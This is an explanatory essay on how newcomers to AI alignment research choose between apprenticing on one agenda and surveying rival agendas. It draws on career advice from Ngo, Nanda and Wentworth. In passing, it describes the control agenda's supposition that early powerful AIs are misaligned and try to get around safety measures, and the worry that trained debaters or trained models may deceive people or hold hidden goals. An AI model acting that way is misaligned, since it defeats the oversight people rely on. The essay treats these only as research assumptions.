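# Joining one alignment agenda or surveying the field first: how new researchers form judgment

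## What a newcomer to alignment research has to choose between

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and keep doing it once the systems are more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes security, policy and testing models for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers work on different agendas, which are research programs that each have their own view of what makes alignment hard and which work would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. Most entries include a "theory of change", the steps by which the work would make AI safer.

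A newcomer to alignment research has to choose between working on a single agenda under someone who already believes in it and reading across the rival agendas before committing to one. Experienced researchers give conflicting advice about this. People on different agendas often disagree about what the job is, so the choice matters more than it would if they were only using different techniques for the same job.

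### Two agendas and what their researchers assume

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted. No programmer wrote the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what it represents and why it behaves as it does. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes one recent project as training Claude to translate its internal states into text people can read.

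The aim of this agenda has changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long wanted to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted toward work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where their team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for concrete problems on which experiments can show progress. Arb's reviewers estimate, in the website entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work in this newer style.

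Both older and newer interpretability work depends on the assumption that what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to the dangerous ones. Members of High-Actuation Spaces, a small agenda that Arb Research lists, reject this assumption. They argue that interpretability presupposes a stable computational base, linear algebra on graphics chips, and that the present tools for reading and steering a model's internals will not transfer if later AI runs on something else.

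Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of things that most people leave vague: what an agent is, how strongly something optimizes, what makes a good abstraction. According to Arb Research's summary of their theory of change, they first want a rigorous understanding of agents and optimization that holds whatever the agent is made of. They then hope to derive what is impossible and what conditions any aligned optimizer must meet, and finally to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. In a neighboring agenda called tiling agents, Abram Demski studies how a system could modify itself and still keep its goals. A researcher can work on this question with pen and paper, and it is hard to think of an experiment on a current chatbot that would settle it.

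Some agendas have modest aims. According to a comment correcting the entry on Alex Altair's agent foundations group in *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), the group does not expect to solve most of the problems listed. It hopes to understand their nature through formalization, so that others can avoid them, postpone them or solve them better. The same comment says the group averaged two full-time people over 2024.

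*PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), a short forum post, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In June 2026, commenters discussed why anyone would work this way when they could experiment on powerful models. One suggested that the claim probably rested on two ideas: that methods that work on current systems reveal little about how to align superintelligent ones, and that people who aim at current systems drift toward methods that work only because the model is weak. Another argued that experimenting on aligning a superintelligence requires building one, and by then it may be too late. On the other side, a commenter recalled that five years ago many people expected human-level AI to require deep theoretical insight into intelligence, but computing power, data and trial and error turned out to be enough. This commenter expects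 alignment to come the same way. If the argument about having to build a superintelligence first is right, it shows a limit of experiments but gives no reason to think that theory will succeed. The commenter who made it conceded that theory "probably won't work".

A newcomer also cannot infer a group's assumptions from its methods alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, does mathematical work, but it studies current kinds of neural networks. Its researchers want formal explanations that predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on many samples would.

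### A field without a shared frame

A frame is the set of concepts and assumptions through which a researcher sees the problem. Suppose a model stops lying in tests after extra training. An interpretability researcher will want to know whether anything inside the model changed or only its answers. An agent foundations researcher may ask whether "lying" has a definition that would still apply to a system that can rewrite itself. Both questions are reasonable, but they lead to years of different work.

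Even a survey of the field depends on a particular view of it. Arb's reviewers tag each agenda with the problems it might help solve, and *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes every problem on their list as a challenge or an assumption within "one particular view of the field". They count 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown. A reader with a different view would list different problems and get different counts.

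People call such a field preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share a frame, methods or standards of progress. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called the shared framework of a mature science its paradigm. The dispute under the June post is decent evidence that the word fits, because people in a mature field such as physics rarely disagree about which of them are working in it. Nguyen and Barnett counted ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals as working on alignment. A commenter answered that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including work on interpretability and on supervising stronger models. Another asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability should count when work that builds on current interpretability did not. Nguyen and Barnett then added a note calling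 their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and saying that they had no strong opinion on where to draw the line.

Any head count depends on that line. The broadest current figure comes from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field. In October 2026 it published an interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, headed by the estimate that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on trying to make AI go well. That description could include policy and operations staff, who probably account for most of the difference between this figure and the commenter's few hundred.

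### Apprenticeship and survey

Apprenticeship means learning research by working within a mentor's or an organization's agenda. The mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises the newcomer's project and usually proposes or approves its topic. A small project from October 2026 is one example.

Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one set changes in response to a small change in each number in another. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, weighting them all equally even though some contribute mostly noise. Kola Ayonrinde led a project to fix this in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which places newer researchers with the company's teams. The new method sorts the model's internal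 states at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the resulting J++ lens brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. When the project began, the host team had already decided that such readings were worth having and had built the first tool for getting them.

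A survey here means reading and asking about several rival agendas before committing to one. Someone doing a survey would have questioned the assumption behind the lens project that reading a model's internals is a good use of a career.

The choice affects two kinds of judgment. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and next steps are worth pursuing, for instance whether to work on the noisy positions in the J-lens or on some other defect. An inside view is a belief that a person can argue for from their own model, without relying on someone else's authority. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published by the research organization FAR.AI, asked researchers for their inside views, with as little deference to other people's opinions as possible. A researcher can have one kind of judgment without the other. They may have excellent taste within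 interpretability but believe in it only because their supervisor does, or they may argue well about every agenda but have no idea which experiment to run next.

### Routes into the field in late 2026

Most people start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, had trained over 10,000 people by 2026, and its shortest free course takes 90 minutes. Short projects often follow. The titles in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) include a reproduction of a FAR.AI study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and a test on Indonesian of activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal states. BlueDot Impact offers up to $20,000 for projects like these, and between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field. The next step can be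 a mentored fellowship such as MATS (2026), one of the best known. Its next program will run for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. MATS accepts technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Doctoral study takes longer, in most cases several years under one supervisor. Some people skip all of this and take a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, often as engineers. People can combine these routes in any order.

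### One newcomer, one year

Imagine a software engineer called Ruth who programs well, has read a few essays on alignment, and has saved enough to spend all of 2027 getting into the field.

In one version of her year, she applies to MATS before the 6 September 2026 deadline and wins a place in an interpretability stream. One mentor or group of mentors runs each stream, and the program matches applicants to streams. In January her mentor suggests a question. Within weeks she knows what an experiment in the area involves, which kinds of result her mentor distrusts, and how often an exciting effect turns out to be a bug. By 10 April she has a write-up, a few colleagues and somebody who can vouch for her. She spends the rest of the year extending the project or working for a team on the same agenda.

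She is less likely to notice what she gives up. She picked interpretability in September, when she knew least, and her opinion of agent foundations comes from casual remarks by the people around her. If her agenda then changes course, as Anthropic's team has just done, she will follow the technical reasons better than any outsider. But she will have little independent basis for judging the change, because nearly everything she believes about the value of the work came from people who do it. Her first mentor's frame, methods and topics may also stay with her for a long time, an effect called mentor imprinting. This would make her less inclined to move away from the agenda later, a move called divergence, and would make the move harder if she tried.

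In the other version she starts January with a reading list. Reading all 800 links in Arb's review at two hours each would take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks full-time, so she picks six agendas and gives each two weeks, which fills the fellowship. For each one she reads the main papers and the standing critiques, writes down what would have to be true for the work to matter, and tries to talk to someone who does it. She needs these conversations because, as Arb Research warns, its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, are specialists in almost none of them, and mostly captured work that is already clear enough to write a paper about.

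By the end of March this Ruth can explain why Nguyen and Barnett and their critics counted so differently, and whose count she prefers. She may have ruled out an agenda she would otherwise have joined by accident. But she has run no experiment and proved no theorem, and no researcher knows her work. She has also lost time. MATS closed its applications 19 weeks before the program began. If she finishes her survey before applying to a program with a similar calendar, she will start in mid-August and have time for only one 12-week fellowship that year. She could fill the gap with small projects of her own, or she could apply in January and choose a stream before doing the reading meant to inform that decision.

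People who advise newcomers like Ruth take one of four positions. Mentor-first advisers say she should join a good researcher's agenda as soon as one will take her, and get breadth later. Survey-first advisers say she should compare the rival agendas and form an inside view before committing to one. Problem-first advisers say she should start by working out for herself what makes alignment hard and what a solution would need, before turning to a mentor or the existing agendas. Advisers who favor a staged approach say she should do a short survey with a fixed end, then a few small projects, and only then find a mentor.

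## The case for joining a mentor's agenda early

Advice to find a mentor first usually starts from the shortage of mentors. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, called alignment "mentorship-constrained", meaning that more people want to do the research than experienced researchers have time to teach. He concluded that people with little research experience should make finding the best mentor they can their main priority, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company.

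The mentor need not work on alignment. Ngo thought most of the best researchers and mentors did not, at least not yet. But because a PhD takes years and he expected powerful AI fairly soon, he said students should make sure their supervisor would be excited to supervise something relevant to alignment.

Ngo's argument supports training under a good researcher early, but it supports joining an alignment agenda early only if the best mentor who will take the new researcher has one. Suppose Ruth joins the lab of a statistics professor. She will learn to design an experiment, spot a confounded result and finish a paper, but the professor has no view on what makes alignment hard, so she will have to get one somewhere else.

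Mentors are still scarce. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that even organizations with money could not grow quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, making admission nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Ruth will probably work with whichever mentor accepts her, so advice to find the best one does not help her decide whether that offer is good enough.

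### Experiments before theories

Ngo also advised beginners to find out what they are good at by looking for fast feedback, which usually means doing a concrete project and not just reading, and seeing how quickly they make progress. If an experiment takes an afternoon, Ruth can discover thirty mistakes in two months. If she spends those months reading about agent foundations, she may misunderstand the central paper in the first week and not find out until she talks to someone in the area.

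He said that junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research", which means thinking about the problem and its possible solutions at a high level, should assume that such work is useless until it ends in code or a theorem. They should also assume that they will have to write the code or prove the theorem themselves. His main exception was threat modeling, which is working out how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from years of experiments might be able to think mostly about the big picture, but he did not think a junior researcher could plan on it.

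Ngo considered deep learning a much shallower field than physics or mathematics, so first-year undergraduate math and decent coding skills are enough to begin. A beginner can replicate a published paper and then try to improve on its technique, learning many of the conceptual foundations of alignment along the way. He likewise advised people entering AI governance to become experts on one topic, branch out from it gradually, and leave broad strategy until later.

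A reader who had quit a job, studied for six months and begun independent research commented on Ngo's post with advice for people without a mentor. The reader took some pride in working independently but called it "very hard" and suspected that people are more productive in organizations. The reader also warned that someone working alone can easily start to think that everything they are doing makes sense.

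Ngo also warned that most research directions fail, and that researchers should look hard for the core intuition for why a direction will succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the advice, because a beginner who has gone straight to experiments is badly placed to find that intuition. Ngo partly addressed the problem with his own list, which put scalable oversight (using AI models to help people judge and train other models), mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory among the most promising directions and called several others overrated. But anyone who chose from the list was relying on his judgment of the field.

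### What a mentor passes on

Neel Nanda wrote *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) as a new interpretability researcher at Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah. He thinks the point of a mentor is to lend the newcomer a conceptual framework, which guides the many small decisions a researcher makes each day. The newcomer absorbs the framework "by supervised learning", as a model is trained on examples with the right answers, and later adds to it.

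Suppose Ruth trains a simple detector on a model's internal states, and it separates true statements from false ones 95 percent of the time. Her mentor asks whether the false statements in her data are longer. They are, and when she evens out the lengths, the accuracy falls to 60 percent. Next time she checks the lengths first. A few months later she has begun to extend her mentor's framework, and correctly distrusts a result for a reason her mentor never mentioned.

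A new researcher can read "check for confounds" in any textbook, but reading it is not enough. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), using the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Hardly any cyclist can state this rule, and someone who memorized it would still fall off. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and thought much of scientific skill was like it. An apprentice picks it up by watching a master work and trying to do the same, and so learns rules that the master has never put into words.

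Polanyi also thought the apprentice has to accept the master's authority for a time, because only someone who can already do the work can see the reasons for doing it a certain way. Ruth cannot fully assess her mentor's framework while she is still learning it. If she insisted on a justification for every correction, she would learn more slowly, and her mentor could not justify them all.

People who hire for the field describe something similar. MATS Research calls research taste perhaps "the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". It also reports that much of what a policy researcher needs to know about how government works is tacit and learned through mentorships and internships in government.

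But tacit skill is a weaker argument for trusting a mentor's choice of agenda, because the case for an agenda consists mostly of claims people can write down, such as the theories of change that Arb Research collects. Nanda considers good intuitions essential for research, but notes that a person can do good research in parts of AI safety without making a catastrophe any less likely. The slides for a talk version of his essay, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, describe research skill as very important but "not the same as truth-tracking".

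Nanda also suggests deciding whether to defer to someone by asking whether they would find out if they were wrong. He defers more readily to mathematicians than to moral philosophers because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. An interpretability mentor finds out within days whether a detector works, but may never find out whether interpretability will prevent a disaster. By this test, Ruth should trust her mentor a great deal about the detector and much less about the value of the agenda, even though her mentor sounds equally confident about both.

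### Ten researchers, one of them right

Nanda's best-known argument for committing is a toy example in which ten good safety researchers all believe different things. A newcomer who weighs everyone's opinion should give each of them a 10 percent chance of being right. Nanda argues that she will still get much more research done if she picks one at random, adopts that person's views completely and dives into their agenda. He thinks this is a much better bet even if only one of the ten is right.

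Whether a new researcher does better by committing to one agenda than by splitting her time among ten depends on how her output grows with effort. Suppose only one of the ten is right and work on the other nine is worth nothing. Let f(x) be the useful work she produces by putting a share x of her time into the right agenda. If she picks one agenda at random, her expected output is f(1)/10. If she splits her time evenly, she produces f(1/10).

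Say a full effort yields 100 units. If output grows in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort yields 10, and picking one agenda and splitting effort among ten are both worth 10. If a tenth yields only 2, splitting is worth 2, while picking one is still worth 10. If a tenth yields 30, splitting is worth 30. So Nanda's conclusion holds only if focus has increasing returns, meaning that ten times the effort produces more than ten times the work.

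That seems a fair assumption for research, at least over the first months. Two weeks on an agenda rarely produce any result, while twenty can produce a paper. Someone who tries to use ten frames at once also gets ten different answers about which experiment to run next. The returns to more time on one agenda must flatten at some point, but Nanda does not estimate where.

Ruth will learn more about whether to join interpretability from her first two weeks of reading about it than from the next two. A survey can also change her chance of picking the right agenda, which the example fixes at one in ten. Suppose a survey reduces her output from a full effort by a fifth, to 80 units, but raises that chance to 20 percent. She can then expect 16 units instead of 10. If it raised the chance only to 12 percent, she could expect 9.6 units and would have done better to skip it. The example gives her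 a reason to commit fully once she has picked an agenda, but it doesn't show that she should pick one without comparing them first.

The example overstates what Ruth would lose by guessing wrong, since she could take most of what she learned about running experiments to another agenda. The field also stands to gain more from such gambles than she does, because if a hundred newcomers each picked at random, about ten would choose the right agenda. Nanda thinks basically every safety researcher with ideas for an agenda should get funding and enough people to carry it out, including those whose agendas he considers worthless. Newcomers who choose by personal fit and defer to others on the rest help supply those people.

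However, newcomers go where there are mentors, stipends and well-known names, rather than picking at random. A small agenda that happened to be right might get none of the hundred.

### Working on a view without believing it

To follow Nanda's advice, Ruth has to give interpretability a 10 percent chance of being the right approach and still work every day as if it were. Nanda therefore distinguishes between the view he forms from his own models and intuitions and his all-things-considered view, which also takes into account the people who disagree. He bases big decisions on the all-things-considered view because he expects it to be more accurate.

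The distinction also helps keep other people from overestimating how many researchers independently agree. Nanda describes working on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a little skeptical of Alice, but he sees that two people believe in it and joins in. Unless all three say whose judgment they are relying on, Charlie will then count three independent opinions when there may be only one.

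Nanda adds that people can act without an inside view. PhD students take several years to form an inside view of one narrow area, and he thinks whether advanced AI threatens humanity is a much harder question than most thesis topics. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was "still very confused". He suggests spending about a tenth of one's time on strategy and forming views, with more early on when a major career decision is coming, and changing direction later if the chosen one looks bad. He once believed he had to settle which research directions were useful before he graduated, and this made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field.

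His own route was less abrupt than the toy example suggests, because he in effect surveyed the field before committing. Before joining Anthropic, he took a year out for three internships at different institutions, one on mathematical theory, one on fairness and bias in machine learning, and one on interpretability. He also took an introductory course and tried to ask every researcher he met how their work would matter. Even then he was unsure that interpretability was the best option, and he expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings.

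Most people probably can't keep the two kinds of belief apart for long. Nanda ranks motivation first among his reasons for wanting an inside view, because he finds it really hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. If Ruth is like him, a 10 percent belief will make her uncomfortable, and the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to become more confident. The people she has lunch with every day chose the same agenda and will gladly encourage that confidence.

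Ngo describes a similar experience in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to speed up AI development. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that the social dynamics there warped his reasoning. While writing the history, he discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post in the debate over criticizing AI companies. He thinks he did it because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

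A commenter under the same post argued more generally that people who do harm for money usually do so unknowingly, because their beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks acceptable or even helpful. In the commenter's view, intelligence only gives them smarter justifications. Another commenter described a trained habit of noticing the pull of status and treating it as a trap, but was not sure others could learn it except from experience.

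These reports come from people who noticed the problem, and those who never notice it will not write about it. Ngo is also describing a powerful employer, which probably exerts a stronger pull than a 12-week fellowship. Nanda, by contrast, made absorbing as many of Olah's frameworks as he could one of his top priorities in 2022, and three years later he and his own team made their shift to pragmatic interpretability. A person can evidently adopt a mentor's frame and later revise it, but a handful of cases is too few to tell how often this happens.

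Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions state the beliefs behind them, and say openly when one of those beliefs turns out to be wrong or their reasons change. Ruth could do this the weekend before her fellowship starts, when she is least attached to the work, by writing down how likely she thinks interpretability is to help and which results would make her leave.

### How the advice has aged

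The clearest recent support for early commitment comes from MATS Research's interviews with employers. They cared most about an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had worked directly with the candidate, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Most technical organizations also wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda, which is what an apprentice practices.

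The same interviews also give her reasons for caution. Employers complained that three-month projects are often too short to show whether a fellow is independent or merely performs well under close supervision. Most of the technical organizations expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. The interviewees also wanted researchers with a broad view of which threats are plausible, which agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. These findings are impressions from interviews, and MATS Research, which places newcomers with mentors, has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. But it had no obvious motive to recommend breadth.

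Nanda now recommends a more gradual start to people entering his own area. His 2025 guide puts a month of basics and a series of small projects before any full project.

Ngo's position has changed much more. In *What just happened?* he writes that he can no longer defend deferring to the field's consensus about which research will help. He hopes a few courageous people will become emotionally, socially and financially independent of the existing field so they can think clearly about what went wrong. He now worries about scalable oversight, which he recommended in 2023. He expects most of the work on it to produce useful training data for current models without making much stronger models reliably safe to oversee. Someone who trusted his earlier list and joined that agenda would have spent three years on work whose value he now doubts.

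Resolution, the organization formerly called Sequent, offered Richard Ngo a research job in 2026, and he signed within days. It then withdrew the offer because it feared his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he called it "a significant mistake" to have accepted without thinking much more carefully about how joining might be bad, and he advised others against working there. Losing the job may have influenced that judgment, and he was an experienced hire with other options. But if he could sign too quickly after years inside two AI companies, a beginner could too.

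In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Ngo said that research institutions constrain people even when the pressure is subtle. He gave the example of tenured professors, who are free to study anything but keep working on what they studied before tenure. He sees it as his job to protect his own thinking from such pressure.

None of this retracts his claim that beginners need mentors, and he still takes beginners on. On one of his MATS pages, *Richard Ngo*, he offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week and requires no particular qualifications. His fellows have "a lot of freedom" in choosing a topic if they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. In 2023, by contrast, he told junior researchers to regard conceptual work as useless until it led to code or theorems. On a second MATS page he invites theoretically inclined fellows to help him build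 a theory of agents as coalitions, work he describes as "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory". A newcomer who accepts that invitation joins a mentor's agenda early, even though this mentor tells people not to defer to the field.

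## The case for reading across rival agendas first

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies the theory of agency, recommends broad reading to people who do not plan to join anyone's agenda. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that alignment researchers lack the right frames as well as the answers. Wentworth is fairly sure the current frames are not enough, so he considers finding better ones central to the job. The field therefore needs people who understand it as a whole and are not committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organizations.

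Wentworth compares alignment with optics before Newton. According to Kuhn, each writer on optics in that period had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Wentworth expects alignment researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and strategy to people who share none of them, which he thinks they need to do to get funding or useful comments. The more they read of other people's work, the better they can explain their own in terms those people understand.

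Reading also shows which strategies people have already tried. Ruth knows programming and some machine learning and reads the usual blogs, and Wentworth warns that someone with that background will often have ideas that others had first.

He advises newcomers to skim the main agendas and go deeper into the ones closest to what they want to do. He wrote for people with roughly graduate-level technical knowledge who want to set their own direction, and he didn't cover mentored routes. His argument shows that the field needs some uncommitted people, but not that Ruth should be one of them.

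His claim about frames still looks right. Vincent Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* lists questions for discussion at an alignment workshop in December 2025, including whether researchers are thinking about alignment the right way and whether "agent" is a good concept for thinking about AI in the abstract. Arb Research offers a little evidence of convergence. It quotes a researcher who had watched collaborators drift apart for a decade and then felt that a circle of colleagues had arrived at a shared space, though that is only one circle in a field with dozens of agendas.

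### Hamming's questions

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and about a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

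Wentworth asks newcomers to alignment what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. He thinks their most common mistake is to have no model of the main bottlenecks or of how their work would help.

Suppose Ruth says the most important problem is that nobody knows what a model is thinking, and that she will solve it by building better detectors. After a few weeks in an interpretability stream, she can defend the detectors, but she can't defend calling the problem the most important until she knows what the other problems are. She should ask researchers on different agendas, because they will give her different lists.

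The questions can discourage modest people. Wentworth dismisses the objection that minor contributions matter too, because he expects his readers to want to make major ones. But he also quotes a comment from Steven Byrnes, who is now an established researcher. Byrnes said he never thought of himself as aiming for a major contribution, and told others like him not to let Wentworth scare them off.

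### Assumptions that insiders leave unstated

People rarely argue for a belief that everyone around them shares. The largest agenda in Arb Research's review is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs through training until it behaves well. The reviewers estimate that it occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people, mostly at AI companies, and call it leaderless and "unselfconscious". To write down its theory of change, they had to list about a dozen assumptions, including that training does not give a model hidden goals of its own, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment.

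Researchers on a rival agenda called control start from nearly the opposite position. They suppose that early powerful AIs are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work out of them. Reading the two entries together reveals the assumptions behind the iterative approach. A new hire on a training team could easily work for a year without hearing anyone question those assumptions.

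Agendas with one leader are often more explicit about their assumptions. Byrnes (2026) begins his yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, by stating the ones behind his work. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm differs from large language models and is more powerful. If he is right, much of what interpretability researchers learn from language models may not apply to the AI he worries about. Because he states these assumptions, Ruth can decide whether she agrees with them.

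Even people who know an agenda well can disagree about what it is for. In debate, a form of scalable oversight, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and researchers hope that true claims will be easier to argue for than false ones. A commenter under *AGI safety career advice* asked whether supporters of debate believe it could be the basis of a full solution, or only that it will work long enough to help people find one. The commenter thought the stronger belief was clearly false, because the debaters are trained to win and nothing guarantees that they will keep answering questions honestly.

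Another participant rejected the distinction, arguing that a method is good enough if it aligns an AI that can then solve alignment for its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The commenter replied that nobody knows when such a method will fail, and that work on debate itself is unlikely to tell them. The commenter thought a new researcher should study debate long enough to find the assumptions it depends on, and then work on those.

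The two of them did not agree, but Ruth could learn from the exchange to ask how anyone could tell that the method was about to stop working. She might not learn that from a debate team.

### What the critics of natural abstractions wrote

Ngo's advice to newcomers listed research directions he did not recommend, including Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. An abstraction keeps a few facts about something and drops the rest. The temperature of a gas, for example, leaves out where each molecule is. The main hypothesis, as *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) summarizes it, is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is true, an AI's idea of a tree, or perhaps of what people value, might be close enough to a human's for researchers to find it inside the system and use it.

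In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo originally wrote that he had seen compelling critiques of the core intuitions behind the directions on his list, but no compelling defenses. For natural abstractions, he linked to two critiques, one of them by Chan, Lang and Jenner. A commenter quoted both to point out that neither attacked the core intuitions. Chan, Lang and Jenner had called abstractions an important direction and were glad that someone was working on them. The other critic had independently come to the same hope years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work on alignment. The commenter concluded that natural abstractions might be a better-than-average choice for new researchers.

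Ngo called this a good point and said he would edit the post. The post now says that many newcomers overrate these directions. Natural abstractions is still on the list, with the same critiques linked.

The commenter was right about the core intuitions, but that does not support the commenter's conclusion about new researchers. Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticized the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods. A beginner could have good reason to avoid an agenda that began with a sound idea but has made little progress. Neither critique, as quoted, compared natural abstractions with the average agenda.

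Ruth could not have judged the mathematics in a fortnight, since the critics had to write out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results before they could assess them. But she could have read their conclusions in an afternoon and seen that they did not support the reason Ngo gave. If she had relied on his list, she would have ruled out an agenda for a reason he dropped as soon as somebody checked it.

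### How to survey seventy agendas

Arb Research's review of the year to 30 November 2025 covers about 70 agendas. It has more than twice as many links as the 2024 edition, partly because the reviewers searched harder. If Ruth spent two weeks on each agenda, she would need about 140 weeks to study them all, so she has to choose which ones to study.

A new researcher could choose agendas that are based on different views of how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about future ones. Someone who works only on current models will see plenty of evidence that they are well aligned, but little that supports his worry about future models.

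Arb's reviewers tag each agenda by the difficulty it is meant to handle and the kind of work it involves. They class monitoring a model's written reasoning as engineering for the average case. They class *Natural abstractions* as worst-case work with a "cognitive" approach, which means trying to understand the algorithms inside a system. If all six of Ruth's agendas are engineering for the average case, she will learn six techniques based on the same view of the problem.

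She should also read more than one overview of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, puts risk assessment first and then covers how to specify, build and verify a system. Someone who started there might think of safety as a series of engineering stages and miss the argument about whether today's models are the right thing to study. A single postdoctoral researcher wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) and warns that it probably favors the areas they know best.

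For each agenda, she should ask someone who works on it for a theory of impact, or what Arb calls a theory of change. Wentworth's, in *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), is to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to make interpretability work reliably, then look for a good target among an AI's own concepts and redirect the AI's search toward it. Ruth can then list what this plan requires. The AI must have a concept close to the one people want, researchers must be able to find it, and the AI must contain something like a search that they can redirect.

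Next she should restate the theory to its proposer in her own words. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, someone evaluating Wentworth's grant application told him that a "current strawman" of his work was that he was identifying and manipulating the concepts an AI uses, "just like everyone else these days". A blunt summary like this is more useful than a polite one because the proposer can say exactly which part is wrong.

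Ruth should then look for the claim that would change the researcher's mind, often called a crux. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), an edited talk, sets out such claims. Its speaker expected to find many of his own statements dumb within a year, so Ruth should date her notes.

Cruxes also make it easier to compare two people's views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is far more pessimistic about alignment than most researchers. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his known disagreements with Yudkowsky to one question, whether an AI will think in concepts that people could recognize. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right about it. Ruth can look for evidence on that question instead of settling every argument between them. She could start with a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, listed in Arb's entry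 on *Natural abstractions*, on whether different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways.

Finally, Ruth can test how well she understands other people's views. *Research Hamming Questions* suggests picking a few people with good judgment and guessing how they would answer its questions. She can write down her guesses, then ask those people and compare.

### Feedback, paralysis and good writing

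Readers who also paraphrase and guess can discover a misunderstanding in one conversation. Advisers who prefer hands-on work object that reading gives no feedback, and they are right about people who only read. Wentworth says people often reply to questions and attempted summaries on LessWrong, the web forum where he publishes most of his work. Experienced researchers ignore most posts there but are much more likely to respond when someone asks them directly.

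Ruth will learn from these replies whether she has understood an agenda, but not whether it will work. A mentor can't give her reliable feedback on that either. But by surveying first, she does lose the chance to find out whether she is good at the work. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo writes that for most pairs of AGI safety jobs, the difference between a great and a mediocre personal fit is much larger than other differences in impact. If so, a survey will mostly help her compare things that matter less than fit. Ngo's claim is hard to reconcile with Nanda's example, in which nine of ten agendas are worth nothing, because being a great fit for a worthless agenda does no good. A survey is worth more when the agendas differ more in value.

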